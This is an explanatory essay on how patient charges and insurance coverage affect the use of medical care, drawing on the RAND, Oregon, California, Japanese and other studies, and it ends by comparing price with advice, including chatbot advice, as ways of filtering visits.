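Random assignment makes groups comparable only if people accept the plan they get. Of the people offered free care, 88% joined and stayed to the end, compared with 63% of those offered the 95% plan. Most of the gap arose at the start, when 24% refused the 95% plan and 6% refused free care.

This could bias the results in either direction. Healthy people may have seen little point in joining a plan that paid only 5% of their bills. The 95% group would then have been sicker than the free-care group, and the effect of price would look too small. But if the people who refused expected large bills, the 95% group would have been healthier and the effect would look too big. The lump sum could not fully correct for either bias, because it didn't depend on how much illness a family expected.

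Aron-Dine and colleagues found that the people who completed the experiment differed between plans even before it began, for example in how often they had seen a doctor. Lin and Sacks attribute this result to the small 50% plan, where random assignment may have failed. When they left that plan out, the same kind of test did not detect such differences between the remaining groups. These tests cover only characteristics that the researchers recorded.

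Unfiled claims also exaggerated the effect. A patient on the 95% plan who was far from the cap got back only five cents per dollar, so had little reason to file a claim. The RAND team checked doctors' records and found that people on the 95% plan had not claimed for 12% of their outpatient spending, compared with 4% among people with free care. Correcting for this reduces the estimated fall in spending only slightly, from $845 a year to $786.

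The re-analysis includes a deliberately pessimistic calculation of how much the refusals could have biased the results. It assumes that the free-care participants who spent the most are the ones who would have refused the 95% plan. Completion was 88% with free care and 63% on the 95% plan, and that 25-point gap is 28% of the free-care figure. The calculation therefore removes the highest-spending 28% of free-care participants and compares the rest with the participants on the 95% plan.

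On a logarithmic measure, which gives great weight to people who go from some spending to none, the original estimate was that the 95% plan lowered spending by 75%. This correction and the one for missing bills reduce the estimate to 49%. The plan still lowers the share of people using any outpatient care, but by 8 percentage points instead of 17. The fall in average dollar spending disappears, because a few very ill people account for so much of the total. The fall in hospital care also disappears. These are the smallest effects that the assumptions allow, and the true effects are probably larger.

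The economist John Nyman raised a more specific objection in 2007, about people who joined the experiment and later left. In a passage quoted by the blog Overcoming Bias, he pointed out that 5 of 1,294 adults with free care (0.4%) left voluntarily, compared with 179 of 2,664 on plans with charges (6.7%). He thought those on plans with charges had most likely left because they had just learned they needed an expensive hospital procedure. Leaving let them return to their old insurance, which often paid hospital bills in full. The experiment's records would then omit their hospital stays, making it look as if the charges had kept people out of hospital.

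The original researchers, Newhouse, Brook and colleagues, called this implausible in *Attrition in the RAND Health Insurance Experiment* (2008), because a family facing a hospital stay would have lost money by leaving. They added that people who left had used no more or less care beforehand than people who stayed, and that many observational studies had found similar effects of patient charges. Nyman replied in *Health plan switching and attrition bias in the RAND health insurance experiment* that a sixteenfold difference in the rate of leaving was compelling evidence for his view.

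No known records show how much care these people used after they left, so the experiment can't settle the question for hospital stays. The result for ordinary visits is more secure, because people who left to have an operation could hardly explain a 40% difference in how often everyone else saw a doctor.

### Temporary and lasting price cuts

A family that reaches its cap in October has free care until its new year of coverage begins, so it has a reason to fit in check-ups and dental work before then. The original researchers looked for this behaviour and concluded that it was unimportant, except in dental care.

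Lin and Sacks found more of it by looking at the end of each year of coverage. In the first half of the year, people on plans with charges spent about $125 a month, and people with free care spent about $175. By the last month the two groups spent about the same, although only a third of the first group had reached the cap and the others were still paying. The people who had reached it must therefore have spent more than they would have if care had always been free.

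They estimate that lowering the patient's share of the bill by 10 percentage points raises spending by $17 a month if the cut is temporary and unexpected, and by $7 if it is permanent. The gap is widest for dental work and check-ups, which people can easily reschedule, and small for acute illness. It is also smaller for the number of episodes than for spending. The original researchers may have missed the effect because they looked at the weeks around when a family reached its cap, when many families didn't yet know they had reached it.

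This helps explain why other studies find much stronger responses. Some look at families in which one member's accident takes the whole family over its deductible, which makes everyone's care cheaper for a few months. These studies have found elasticities of −0.5 to −1.5. For a lasting change in what patients pay, an estimate near −0.2 is more relevant.

The experiment was temporary, and participants knew when it would end. Devereux, Balesh Abadi and Omran (2019), in *Correcting for Transitory Effects in RCTs*, found that spending jumped in the final year, by about 14% with free care and 7% on the 95% plan. Families were randomly assigned to three-year or five-year terms, which made it possible to separate this jump from the general rise in spending over time. Correcting for the jump moves the elasticities for outpatient care and drugs about 0.02 closer to zero, which is small compared with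 the uncertainty over which price to use.

### Did poorer families respond less?

Acquatella (2023), in *The Demand Elasticity of Health Care Spending for Low-Income Individuals*, argues that the average response to price in the poorest third of RAND families was close to zero. Many of them used no care even when it was free. The paper's explanation is that a visit still requires bus fare and time off work, which are harder to spare on a low income. Poorer people who did use care were about as sensitive to price as anyone else.

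The evidence for a response near zero is weak. In Acquatella's own averages, the poorest third spent 27% less on the 95% plan than with free care, and the richest third spent 29% less. Only the middle third differed much from the others, spending 56% less. Acquatella acknowledges that medical spending varies so much from person to person that the data can't rule out equal responses in all three groups.

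The original report also contains contrary evidence on whether people sought care at all. In the poorest third, 83% used some care when it was free and 62% did on the 95% plan, a drop of 21 points. In the richest third, the drop was 16 points. The cap on what families paid was usually a share of income, so poorer families had lower caps and reached free care sooner. That would make their total spending look less responsive to price than it would be under a uniform charge.

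### Using −0.2 elsewhere

The results soon influenced what patients paid. When Xerox raised its employees' medical charges in 1983, it told them that a RAND study had found a significant decrease in spending among people who paid more of their medical costs. The Congressional Research Service's *Alternatives for Modeling Results from the RAND Health Insurance Experiment* later called the experiment "the epochal analysis" of how such charges affect spending.

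For visits to clinicians outside hospital, the experiment supports a price elasticity between −0.17 and −0.31, depending on the size of the charge. This range applies to Americans under 62 who received 1970s medicine and paid a lasting, capped monetary charge.

The experiment varied only the money price, and people with free care still had to travel and wait. If money made up $32 of a $75 full price, as in the earlier example, then by Acton's formula an elasticity of −0.2 for money would mean about −0.47 for the full price. If the length of visits and their full price both halved, as in the earlier calculation, clinicians' hours would fall to 69% of their old level, rather than the 57% implied by an elasticity of −0.2. Faster visits would give clinicians more work only if demand were more than twice as responsive as −0.47.

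The estimate of −0.2 doesn't measure what happens when a whole country changes its charges, because the experiment gave free care to too few people to lengthen waits for a doctor. In the smallest site, the South Carolina county, 359 people out of about 34,000 had free care. If everybody's care became free and the number of doctors stayed the same, waits would grow and visits would rise by less than the experiment suggests.

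Between 1950 and 1984, American medical spending rose sevenfold after inflation, while the share that patients paid themselves fell from 66% to 28%. Manning and colleagues estimated that wider insurance explained perhaps a tenth of the increase, since spending in the experiment was only about 1.5 times as high under free care as under the 95% plan. New treatments such as kidney dialysis accounted for much of the rest. Insurance may have encouraged companies and hospitals to develop them, but a five-year experiment could not measure that effect.

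## Later experiments with insurance and patient charges

All the RAND families had insurance, and the experiment varied how generous it was. In 2008 a lottery in Oregon created a bigger change by giving some uninsured adults with low incomes the chance of free care. Most other studies since RAND have used cases where insurers or governments changed charges for their own reasons, for example by adding a $10 fee or lowering the charge once patients reach a certain age.

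### The Oregon lottery

Medicaid is the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. In 2008 Oregon had a limited number of Medicaid places for adults who didn't qualify in the usual ways, such as through pregnancy or disability. Almost 90,000 people joined a waiting list, and the state drew about 30,000 names between March and September. Applicants had to be aged 19 to 64, have been uninsured for six months and have an income below the federal poverty level, which was $10,400 a year for a single person. Those who enrolled paid at most $20 a month in premiums and nothing when they used care.

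Many winners never enrolled, because they didn't apply or turned out not to qualify. Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues (2012) reported in *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* that winners were only about 25 percentage points more likely than losers to have insurance in the following year. The researchers therefore compared all winners with all losers and divided the difference in their use of care by the increase in coverage. For example, winning added about 0.1 emergency visits per person, which implies about 0.4 extra visits for each person who gained coverage (0.1 / 0.25). This method assumes that winning affected people's use of care only by getting them insured.

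For *The Oregon Experiment* (2013), Baicker, Taubman and colleagues interviewed 12,229 participants in the Portland area about two years after the lottery. Those who had lost the lottery reported an average of 5.5 visits to a doctor's office in the past year. Medicaid coverage raised this by 2.7 visits, or about half. The 95% confidence interval for the increase, 0.9 to 4.5 visits, excludes zero but leaves its size uncertain. The researchers estimated that coverage raised total medical spending by about 35%.

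Office visits rose from 5.5 to 8.2, which gives an arc elasticity of −2.7/13.7, or −0.20, the same as the usual RAND figure. But when a price falls to zero, the arc elasticity doesn't depend on the starting price, so the match is only weak evidence that the two groups were equally sensitive to price.

### Emergency visits rose as well

American policymakers often argued that wider insurance would reduce emergency visits, since people who could afford a family doctor would no longer need to go to a hospital with a sore throat. Taubman, Allen and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Medicaid Increases Emergency-Department Use*, using records from 12 Portland-area hospitals to follow about 25,000 lottery participants for 18 months.

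People who lost the lottery averaged 1.02 emergency visits. Medicaid coverage added 0.41 visits, an increase of about 40%, and raised the share of people who made any visit from 34.5% to 41.5%. The researchers examined many types of patient and visit and found no decrease in any of them. Of the extra 0.41 visits, about 0.30 were for problems that a doctor's office could have treated or that needed no immediate care. Easier access to a family doctor should have replaced these visits first. Visits rose on weekdays, when doctors' offices are usually open, as well as at night and on weekends.

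The interviews were too imprecise to detect the increase in emergency visits found in the hospital records. Based on participants' reports about the past year, Medicaid led to only 0.09 more visits, which could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.23 to a rise of 0.42, and the increase in the hospital records, about 0.27 a year, lies well inside it. The study has no comparable records for office visits, so the figure of 2.7 depends on people's memories.

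The research team added another year of hospital records and found that the increase in emergency visits persisted through the second year. Coverage added 0.17 visits per person in the first six months and 0.15 in the last six months of the second year, a difference that could easily be chance. Some observers had expected visits to fall back once the newly insured had found a regular doctor and dealt with old complaints. *Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, a summary of results from the National Bureau of Economic Research, concludes that there was no sign of people replacing emergency visits with office visits, and that Medicaid, if anything, made them more likely to use both.

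Medicaid raised the share of people who had both an office visit and an emergency visit within a year by 13.2 percentage points. If the increases in the two kinds of visit had been unrelated, the share would have risen by 9.9 points. The gap suggests that the same people were adding both kinds of visit, but each number has a standard error of 3.5 points, so it is weak evidence that one kind of visit led to the other. It is better evidence against office visits replacing emergency visits, which should have made the rise smaller than 9.9 points.

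Office visits can lead to emergency visits. One participant told the researchers about going to a doctor's office and being sent straight to the emergency department because of very high blood sugar. A doctor adds a referral by finding something urgent in a patient who would otherwise have stayed at home, and a chatbot might do the same.

The Oregon result is discouraging for anyone who expects easier first contact to relieve the rest of the health system. People got free access to a family doctor, used it, and made more use of hospitals too. But Medicaid also made emergency visits free, so people had less reason to avoid them. A chatbot makes advice cheap without changing the charge for an emergency visit, so people have more reason to use it instead of an emergency department than Oregon's patients had to use a family doctor instead. To isolate the effect of the price of first contact,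 researchers need a price change that leaves hospital charges alone.

### A $10 fee for retired Californians

In January 2002, an insurance scheme for California's public employees began charging retired members of some of its plans $10 to see a doctor, which had previously been free. *Patient Cost-Sharing, Hospitalization Offsets, and the Design of Optimal Health Insurance* (Chandra, Gruber and McKnight, 2007) compared these members with retirees in the scheme's other plans, where the charge for a visit did not change. The study used records for 70,912 people, nearly all over 65, an age group that the RAND experiment had left out.

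Office visits fell by 0.13 per person per month from 0.75, a drop of 17.5%. Part of the drop came from members moving visits earlier. They knew the fee was coming, and visits jumped in the three months before it began. When the researchers left out the quarters just before and after the fee began, the drop was 12.6%. The arc elasticity is −0.10 with those quarters and −0.07 without them.

The scheme also raised drug charges for the same people at the same time, from about $1 to about $8.50 per prescription, and they filled about a fifth fewer prescriptions. People often see a doctor to get a prescription, so the higher drug charges may explain some of the drop in visits. If so, the $10 fee alone had an even smaller effect.

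### Charges that change with age in Japan

Japan's national insurance covers everyone, the government sets one price list for the whole country, and patients can go to almost any doctor without a referral. They pay a percentage of the bill that depends mainly on age. Until 2014, most people's share fell from 30% to 10% when they turned 70. Since 69-year-olds and 70-year-olds have much the same health, a jump in the use of care at 70 is probably due to the lower price.

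The economist Hitoshi Shigeoka used this comparison in *The Effect of Patient Cost Sharing on Utilization, Health, and Risk Protection* (2014) and found an elasticity of about −0.2 for both outpatient visits and hospital admissions. A later analysis of insurance claims, *The effects of patient cost-sharing on health expenditure and health*, found a weaker response, with an elasticity of −0.07 for outpatient spending. The elasticity was close to zero among people with lower incomes, −0.08 in the middle group and −0.11 among those with higher incomes.

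That pattern resembles Acquatella's claim that the poorest RAND families hardly responded to price. Yet the Oregon participants were poorer than almost any of these groups and responded strongly, possibly because they had no insurance before, so even an ordinary visit could mean a bill they couldn't pay.

Comparisons around a birthday measure what people do soon after a price change. Komura and Bessho (2025), in *Dynamics of Consumer Responses to Medical Price Changes*, followed the effects for much longer. In April 2014 Japan raised the share of medical bills that people aged 70 to 74 pay from 10% to 20%, but only for those born in or after April 1944. Slightly older people kept the 10% rate, and everyone paid 10% from age 75. So two groups born a few years apart paid different rates for five years and the same rates before and after.

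While their share of the bill was twice as high, the younger group spent 4% less on outpatient care, which gives an elasticity of −0.06. The gap did not shrink over the five years. For drugs it was between 3% and 6%, and for hospital care about 2%. (Monthly limits on what patients pay make these responses look somewhat weaker than they are, especially for hospital care, where many patients reach the limit.)

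After both groups turned 75 and faced the same charges again, the group that had previously faced higher charges still spent about 2.5% less on outpatient care. The difference faded over the next two years or so. Komura and Bessho suggest that people who see doctors less often for several years get used to going less. They also note that only one group's price changed at 75, and some of its members may have been slow to notice. Either way, a study that ends a few months after a price change can miss part of the effect.

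Two smaller Japanese studies are consistent with a modest response. *Impacts of cost-sharing rate increment on the expenditure of outpatient care* found that spending on physician visits fell immediately when people aged 75 and over with relatively high incomes had to pay 20% of the cost instead of 10%, but it describes all the resulting elasticities as small. *Co-insurance and health care utilization in Japanese patients with rheumatoid arthritis* found that cutting the patient's share from 30% to 10% at age 70 changed how much care people with this painful chronic joint disease used, while a cut from 30% to 20% had no detectable effect.

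### Free care and nearly free care

Many Japanese towns pay some or all of the charges for children's medical care, with rules that differ by town and by the child's age. In *Is Zero a Special Price?*, Iizuka and Shigeoka (2022) used these differences to compare free visits with visits that cost very little. They found that demand jumps when the price reaches zero, and that a charge as small as $2 per visit prevents the jump.

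Ordinary demand curves, such as Bessen's, don't predict this, because removing the last $2 should add only the few visits that the $2 charge had prevented. Iizuka and Shigeoka mention the idea from consumer research that people may see greater benefits in a product because it is free.

The small charge mostly affected children who needed care least. According to Iizuka's summary of the work, it reduced frequent visits by healthier children by 29.7% but didn't stop sicker children from seeing a doctor at least once a month. Iizuka and Shigeoka's earlier paper, *Free for Children*, found that children's use of care was on the whole considerably less sensitive to price than adults', but that the response was much larger when a town introduced a small charge for care that had been free.

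People can react far more strongly to small charges for preventive products. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Price Is Wrong*, which reviews ten randomised trials, describes a Kenyan deworming programme for children. When the programme replaced free treatment with an average charge of 30 cents per child, the share of children treated fell from 75% to 19%.

But losing free care sometimes has only a modest effect. In *What Does a Deductible Do?*, Brot-Goldberg, Chandra and colleagues studied a large American firm that moved all its employees from free care to a plan with a high deductible. Total spending fell by between 11.8% and 13.8%, entirely because employees used less care. There was no sign that they had learned to look for cheaper providers. The drop is small given that employees went from paying nothing to paying full price for their first visits of the year, although those with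 large bills would soon have passed the deductible.

A chatbot's answers are often free, so people may ask many more questions than they would if there were even a small charge. Iizuka and Shigeoka's results make that plausible, but they studied visits to doctors, which took parents' time even when they were free.

### The estimates side by side

The table includes the RAND figures for comparison. An asterisk marks an elasticity calculated with the arc formula from the averages or percentage changes a study reported.

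| People | Price change | Care | Arc elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| American families under 62 (RAND) | Free v. 25% of the bill | Outpatient | −0.17 |
| American families under 62 (RAND) | 25% v. 95% of the bill | Outpatient | −0.31 |
| Uninsured adults in Oregon | No insurance to free care | Office visits | −0.20* |
| Uninsured adults in Oregon | No insurance to free care | Emergency visits | −0.17* |
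| Retired Californians | Free to $10 | Office visits | −0.07 to −0.10 |
| Retired Californians | About $1 to about $8.50 | Prescriptions | −0.15 |
| American employees | Free to a high deductible | All spending | −0.06 to −0.07* |
| Japanese people turning 70 (Shigeoka) | 30% to 10% of the bill | Outpatient visits, hospital admissions | About −0.2 |
| Japanese people turning 70 (later claims study) | 30% to 10% of the bill | Outpatient spending | −0.07 |
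| Japanese people aged 70 to 74 | 10% v. 20% of the bill | Outpatient spending | −0.06 |
| Japanese people aged 70 to 74 | 10% v. 20% of the bill | Hospital spending | −0.03* |
| Kenyan children | Free to about 30 cents | Deworming treatment | −0.60* |

Except for the Kenyan programme, every elasticity estimate lies between about zero and −0.3. Even if patients received the full benefit of faster visits, clinicians' total hours would rise only if the elasticity were stronger than −1, and none of these estimates comes near that.

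### Why the estimates differ

Some of the variation in elasticities comes from the formula. Suppose a $10 increase in the charge reduces visits by 12.6%, as in California. The arc elasticity is −0.07 if the charge rises from zero to $10, but −0.20 if it rises from $10 to $20, because the price term is 10/10 in the first case and 10/30 in the second. So the table doesn't show that retired Californians were less sensitive to price than the RAND families. The percentage of visits lost is more useful than the elasticity for forecasting the effect of a new $10 fee.

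People bring visits forward when they expect a charge to rise and put them off when they expect it to fall, which makes the initial effect look too large. In California, this accounted for more than a quarter of the apparent drop in visits. Early estimates can also be too small, because people may take years to change their habits fully. In Oregon, the increase in emergency visits was as large after two years as at the start, which suggests that a lasting price cut has a lasting effect.

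The type of care also matters. Patients have less choice about a hospital stay than about an office visit, and in Komura and Bessho's study hospital spending responded to price about half as much as outpatient spending. By contrast, a parent can easily skip a child's deworming treatment, because the child may have no symptoms that day. Questions about minor symptoms are probably closer to deworming than to a hospital stay, because nothing obvious happens if a person doesn't ask.

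Estimates also depend on how many people the price changes for. Oregon's lottery winners, like the RAND families, were too few to lengthen queues. If everyone's charges fall at once, queues may limit the increase at first, but over time hospitals can expand and hire more staff. Chandra and colleagues report that when Amy Finkelstein studied the start of Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, in a 2007 paper, she found a rise in spending that implied an elasticity six times RAND's. They suggested that older people might be more sensitive to price, or that a change to the whole system might have a larger effect than a change for a few people. The retirees in their own study were no more sensitive to price than the RAND families, which favours the second explanation.

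Insurance may also increase care less than expected if patients don't know how to use it or hospitals don't accept it. In a randomised trial in the Indian state of Karnataka, reported in *Effect of Health Insurance in India* (2021), Anup Malani and colleagues offered hospital insurance free to some households and for sale to others. Nearly 79% of households enrolled when the insurance was free, and use of insurance rose, but many people who tried to use theirs were unable to.

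### Does cheaper early care prevent hospital stays?

The RAND experiment found no evidence of offsets, in which cheap early care prevents expensive care later. Later studies in Oregon and Japan can't settle whether offsets exist, because in both places the price of hospital care changed in the same direction as the price of a visit. According to NBER, Oregon's hospital records show a 30% rise in the likelihood of admission among people who gained Medicaid, mostly through admissions that didn't begin in an emergency department. In Japan, people who paid more for outpatient care also spent less on hospital care. Both results are consistent with RAND's, but cheaper early care might have prevented some admissions while cheaper hospital care added more.

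The Japanese results after age 75 are a better test of whether using less care harms health. By then the two groups paid the same for everything, but one had used less care for five years. If that had damaged its members' health, they should have needed more care afterwards. They used less, and their death rates were no different. Similarly, research on Japanese children found that free care increased outpatient spending without reducing later hospital stays for conditions that good early treatment is supposed to prevent.

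California is the main exception. Fees for visits and drugs rose there while hospital charges did not, and the share of retirees who spent time in hospital in a given month rose by 6%. Chandra and colleagues estimate that extra hospital spending offset 20% of what the scheme and the government saved on visits and drugs, and 43% among people with a chronic illness such as diabetes or high blood pressure. They found no effect on hospital spending among the others.

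The overall increase in hospital stays depends on who is counted. It appears among people who remained in the same plan throughout, but when the researchers included everyone who joined or left, hospital stays fell slightly, which they attribute to trends that began before the fees changed. The result for the chronically ill held in both groups.

It is also unclear whether the missed visits or the missed drugs caused the harm. About 40% of the drop in prescriptions among chronically ill people was in drugs for their own illness, and going without those could put someone in hospital within months. A year earlier, the scheme had raised drug charges alone in its other plans, with no clear effect on hospital stays, but this was a weaker test because prescriptions fell by much less.

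The disagreement with RAND may reflect who took part. A healthy 40-year-old who skips a visit is unlikely to end up in hospital as a result, but a 75-year-old with diabetes might. If that explains the disagreement, offsets occur only in people who are already ill, and they depend on treatment that advice alone can't supply.

The changes in patient charges cut California retirees' office visits by an eighth, but may have cut clinicians' total hours by much less because hospital stays rose. For every 10,000 retirees, the changes led to 950 fewer office visits and seven more hospital stays a month. If an office visit takes 15 minutes, the drop in visits saved about 240 hours. The extra stays would offset that if each took 34 hours of doctors' and nurses' time, which is conceivable for a stay of several days with nurses on duty around the clock.

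## Which care people add when the price falls

An extra visit takes a clinician's time whether or not it helps the patient. A health service might choose to hire more clinicians if people mostly add visits that find diabetes or high blood pressure, but it would do better to discourage the extra visits if most are for colds.

### Why economists expect the extra care to be worth little

An insured patient who pays $27 for a $200 visit will book it even if she thinks it is worth only $60. She and her insurer together then spend $200 on something worth $60, a loss of $140. Pauly compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, since each policyholder gains by going but all would be better off if nobody made visits worth less than they cost.

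This argument lets economists estimate the waste from demand alone, without measuring anyone's health. If people judge care correctly, then care that they use when it is free, but not when they pay 95% of the bill, must be worth between 0 and 95 cents per dollar of cost. In the RAND experiment, free care added $231 of spending per person per year compared with the 95% plan. If the values run evenly from 0 to 95 cents, the extra care was worth about $110 to patients and the other $121 was waste. (The cap on what families paid makes this a rough figure.)

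Nyman objects that much of the care that insurance adds is worth more than it costs, especially expensive, life-saving hospital treatment. An uninsured person who can't raise $100,000 for an operation will go without it, however valuable it is. The objection is weaker for a $200 visit, except perhaps among people as poor as the participants in the Oregon experiment.

### When patients misjudge care

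The standard argument also depends on patients knowing what care is worth to them. Baicker, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2015) argue in *Behavioral Hazard in Health Insurance* that patients often don't know, and call the resulting mistakes behavioural hazard. People may skip valuable care that costs them little, or buy useless care at full price.

Suppose a man with high blood pressure feels well. A visit that costs $200 would be worth $600 to him because treatment would lower his risk of a stroke, but he thinks it is worth $20. If he faces a $27 copayment, he stays home and loses a net benefit of $400. If his insurer drops the copayment, he goes. An economist who looked only at demand would conclude that the visit was worth less than $27 to him and count a loss of at least $173, when the true result is a gain of $400.

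In the 2012 working paper by the same three economists, a person gets treated if *b* + *ε* exceeds *p*, where *b* is the true benefit, *ε* is the person's error in valuing it and *p* is the price. For the man with high blood pressure, *b* is $600 and *ε* is −$580. The error can also be positive. A patient with back pain may value a scan at $800 when it will do no good, and would buy it even at the full price of $500. The working paper cites research in which overuse of scans for low back pain doubled the number of operations without improving patients' outcomes.

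People with diabetes take only about 65% of their glucose-lowering drugs. This could be a sensible response to side effects that researchers don't see, but the three economists give two reasons to think that patients also make mistakes. A $10 rise in copayments for cholesterol drugs cut use about as much among people at high risk as among people at much lower risk, who had less to lose. Text reminders also raised the use of asthma drugs by almost 20%, which is odd if patients had already weighed the costs and decided against them. The economists concede that overuse is harder to prove, since a patient may get peace of mind from a test that changes nothing else.

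A trial that gave one group of heart attack patients free preventive drugs and charged another 25% of the cost illustrates how much the two views can differ. According to NBER's research summary *Behavioral Hazard in Health Insurance* (2013), free drugs raised spending by $106 per patient. On the standard view, patients who wouldn't pay 25% of the cost must value the extra drugs at no more than $26.50, so making them free lost at least $79.50 per patient. But deaths also fell, a benefit the researchers valued at $3,000 per patient, for a net gain of $2,894. The $3,000 depends on a difference in death rates, which is hard to measure precisely, but the benefit would still exceed the added spending if it were a tenth as large.

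Much of the research on moral hazard doesn't address the value of the extra care. *Economic Evidence on Cost Sharing and Alternative Insurance Designs*, a systematic review, found that most studies used the term for any extra care and only three reserved it for low-value care.

### Useful and useless care in the RAND experiment

The RAND researchers tested whether charges mainly deter care that does little good. They sorted outpatient care by how well medicine could treat the patient's condition and, for each type, counted the adults who had at least one episode in a year. The figures come from *The Health Insurance Experiment* (Brook, Keeler and colleagues, 2006).

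| How well care works for the condition | Free care | Plans with charges | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly effective, acute | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Highly effective, acute or chronic | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| Highly effective, chronic | 13% | 11% | 15% |
| Quite effective | 23% | 18% | 22% |
| Less effective | 30% | 19% | 37% |
| Rarely effective | 11% | 7% | 36% |
| Rarely effective, and self-care works as well | 39% | 29% | 26% |

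Brook and colleagues conclude that charges reduced effective and ineffective care about equally. Adults may have been somewhat selective, because their use fell most for less effective and rarely effective care. But charges deterred people from highly effective acute care more than from care they could have given themselves.

The results for hospitals are similar. The researchers judged 23% of hospital stays inappropriate, both in the group with free care and in the group that faced charges. People who faced charges had about 20% fewer stays, so for every 100 stays with free care, charges prevented about 5 inappropriate ones and 15 appropriate ones. Doctors also prescribed antibiotics inappropriately at the same rate in both groups.

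The last row of the table is the most relevant to advice. Even among adults who had to pay, 29% saw someone during the year about a condition they could have treated just as well themselves. Most of this care continued despite the charges, and good advice might replace some of it.

### Did the extra care improve health?

Although charges deterred so much effective care, people who paid did not, on average, become less healthy. Brook, Ware and Rogers (1983) studied 3,958 people aged 14 to 61 and found no significant differences between those who paid and those who didn't on eight measures of health and health habits. For the average participant, the confidence intervals were narrow enough to rule out all but a minimal effect.

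Free care did help some groups. It lowered diastolic pressure (the second number in a reading) by 3 mm Hg among people with low incomes and high blood pressure. The RAND team attributed the improvement to more contact with doctors, who found and treated high blood pressure in people not already under care. Brook, Keeler and colleagues projected from blood pressure readings that this would reduce deaths among people with high blood pressure by about 10%, but the experiment did not count deaths.

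Eyesight also improved with free care, because more people had eye examinations and got lenses. Lurie, Kamberg and Brook (1989) found that 78% of low-income people with free care had an eye examination and 30% got lenses, compared with 59% and 20% of those who faced charges.

The poorest and sickest 6% of participants did better with free care on 4 of 30 conditions. Chance alone would produce one or two significant differences in 30 comparisons. The results for blood pressure and eyesight are the most convincing because the researchers could show how those improvements came about. People who faced charges worried less about their health and had fewer days of restricted activity, a measure that includes time spent getting care.

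In Oregon, the researchers measured health about two years after the lottery. The table gives the estimated effects of Medicaid from Baicker and colleagues.

| Measure | Without coverage | Change with Medicaid | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive screening for depression | 30.0% | −9.2 points | −16.7 to −1.6 |
| New diagnosis of diabetes | 1.1% | +3.8 points | 1.9 to 5.7 |
| Taking diabetes drugs | 6.4% | +5.4 points | 1.4 to 9.5 |
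| Systolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | 119.3 | −0.5 | −3.0 to 1.9 |
| Diastolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | 76.0 | −0.8 | −2.7 to 1.0 |
| Average blood sugar (glycated haemoglobin) | 5.3% | +0.01 points | −0.09 to 0.11 |

Depression fell by almost a third. Medical care may not explain all of this drop, because coverage also nearly eliminated catastrophic medical bills, and having fewer money worries may have made people feel better.

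Oregon's results for blood pressure and blood sugar are compatible with a benefit from the extra care. Diabetes drugs lower glycated haemoglobin by about one percentage point in the people who take them. If the share of people taking them rises by 5.4 percentage points, the average should fall by about 0.05 points, and the confidence interval includes a fall of that size. The estimated drop in diastolic pressure, 0.8 mm Hg, was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but it is the same as the average difference between people with free care and people who faced charges in the RAND experiment. As NBER points out, the Oregon estimate does rule out the change of 6 to 9 mm Hg that earlier, non-randomised studies had found.

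Some people may have benefited much more than average. *The High-benefit Approach* describes a later re-analysis in which coverage lowered blood pressure in one subgroup. However, the original researchers found no clear improvement in either of the two subgroups they had chosen in advance: people aged 50 to 64 and people with earlier diagnoses such as diabetes.

Like the RAND families, Oregon's participants added both high-value and low-value care. The share of women over 50 who had a mammogram rose from 29% to 59%. But most of the extra emergency visits were for problems that didn't need an emergency department, and there was no clear change in visits for emergencies that earlier care could not have prevented.

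### Charges, coverage and deaths

Neither experiment was large enough to detect a small change in death rates. Chandra, Flack and Obermeyer (2024), in *The Health Costs of Cost Sharing*, used a quirk in Medicare's drug coverage to study a much larger group. Once a patient's drugs had cost about $2,500 in a calendar year, the patient's share of the bill rose from 25% to 100%. Most people joined around the month they turned 65, and Medicare didn't lower the limit for those who joined partway through the year. In 2008, someone who joined in February could buy an average of $228 of drugs a month through December without exceeding the limit, compared with $628 for someone who joined in September.

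Among people whose early spending put them on course for the limit, each $100 less per month raised deaths in December by 13.9%, from about 118 to about 134 per 100,000 people. People who spent too little to approach the limit showed no such effect. In their working paper, the researchers also ran 541 comparisons among people whose drug coverage did not depend on when they joined, and only 14 showed an effect as large.

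The patients who most needed their drugs cut back the most. For each $100 less per month, people at high risk of a heart attack or stroke went without 2.46 days' worth of heart drugs, compared with 0.60 days' worth for people at lower risk. In a separate survey of older patients, only a third thought that missing their drugs for up to a month could have serious consequences. The pattern of cutbacks is strong evidence of behavioural hazard, since well-informed patients would have given up the least useful drugs first.

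Still, a 14% rise in deaths is surprisingly large for a few missed days of treatment. The researchers think this is because suddenly stopping some drugs, including some for blood pressure, can be more dangerous than never having taken them. If so, the result is weak evidence about the effects of a charge that deters someone from a first visit.

Wider insurance coverage also seems to save lives. *Health Insurance and Mortality* (Goldin, Lurie and McCubbin, 2021) evaluated a randomised programme in which the American tax agency wrote to 3.9 million households that had paid a penalty for being uninsured. The letters increased coverage over the next two years and reduced deaths among middle-aged adults. Chandra, Flack and Obermeyer cite a reduction of 0.09 percentage points a year for this study and almost the same for a study of Medicaid's expansion. An effect of that size would mean about 11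 fewer deaths a year among the 12,229 people interviewed in Oregon, even if all of them had gained coverage, so it's no surprise that the Oregon experiment couldn't show whether coverage reduces deaths.

The study of the letters can't show which care saved lives. But the letters gave people information without changing the price of insurance, and some people benefited from acting on it.

### Price and advice as filters

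An insurer has to set the charge for a visit before anyone knows how much it will help the patient. It can make a proven heart drug free, but the woman with tingling fingers pays the same $27 whether her squeezed nerve will settle on its own or needs surgery. A charge can therefore separate patients only by what they believe about their symptoms, and the RAND results suggest those beliefs are a poor guide to how much a visit will help.

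Good advice can correct those beliefs, bringing *ε* in the economists' formula closer to zero. The man with high blood pressure would learn that his visit is worth far more than $20, and the patient with back pain would learn that the scan is worthless. Useful care could then increase while useless care fell, which no single charge could achieve if both respond to price in the same way.

### How accurate would the advice have to be?

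In the earlier example, 250 of 1,000 symptom episodes would lead to a visit without advice. Suppose a visit would be useful, meaning worth more than it costs, in 100 of the 1,000 episodes. Without advice, people go in 60 of those 100 episodes and in 190 of the other 900.

The table compares a higher charge with medical advice. The charge cuts both useful visits and those that aren't useful by a fifth. The advice recommends a visit in 95% of the cases where one would be useful, but it also recommends some visits that wouldn't be (false alarms).

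| What changes | Useful visits | Other visits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 190 | 250 |
| A higher charge | 48 | 152 | 200 |
| Advice with 10% false alarms, which everyone follows | 95 | 90 | 185 |
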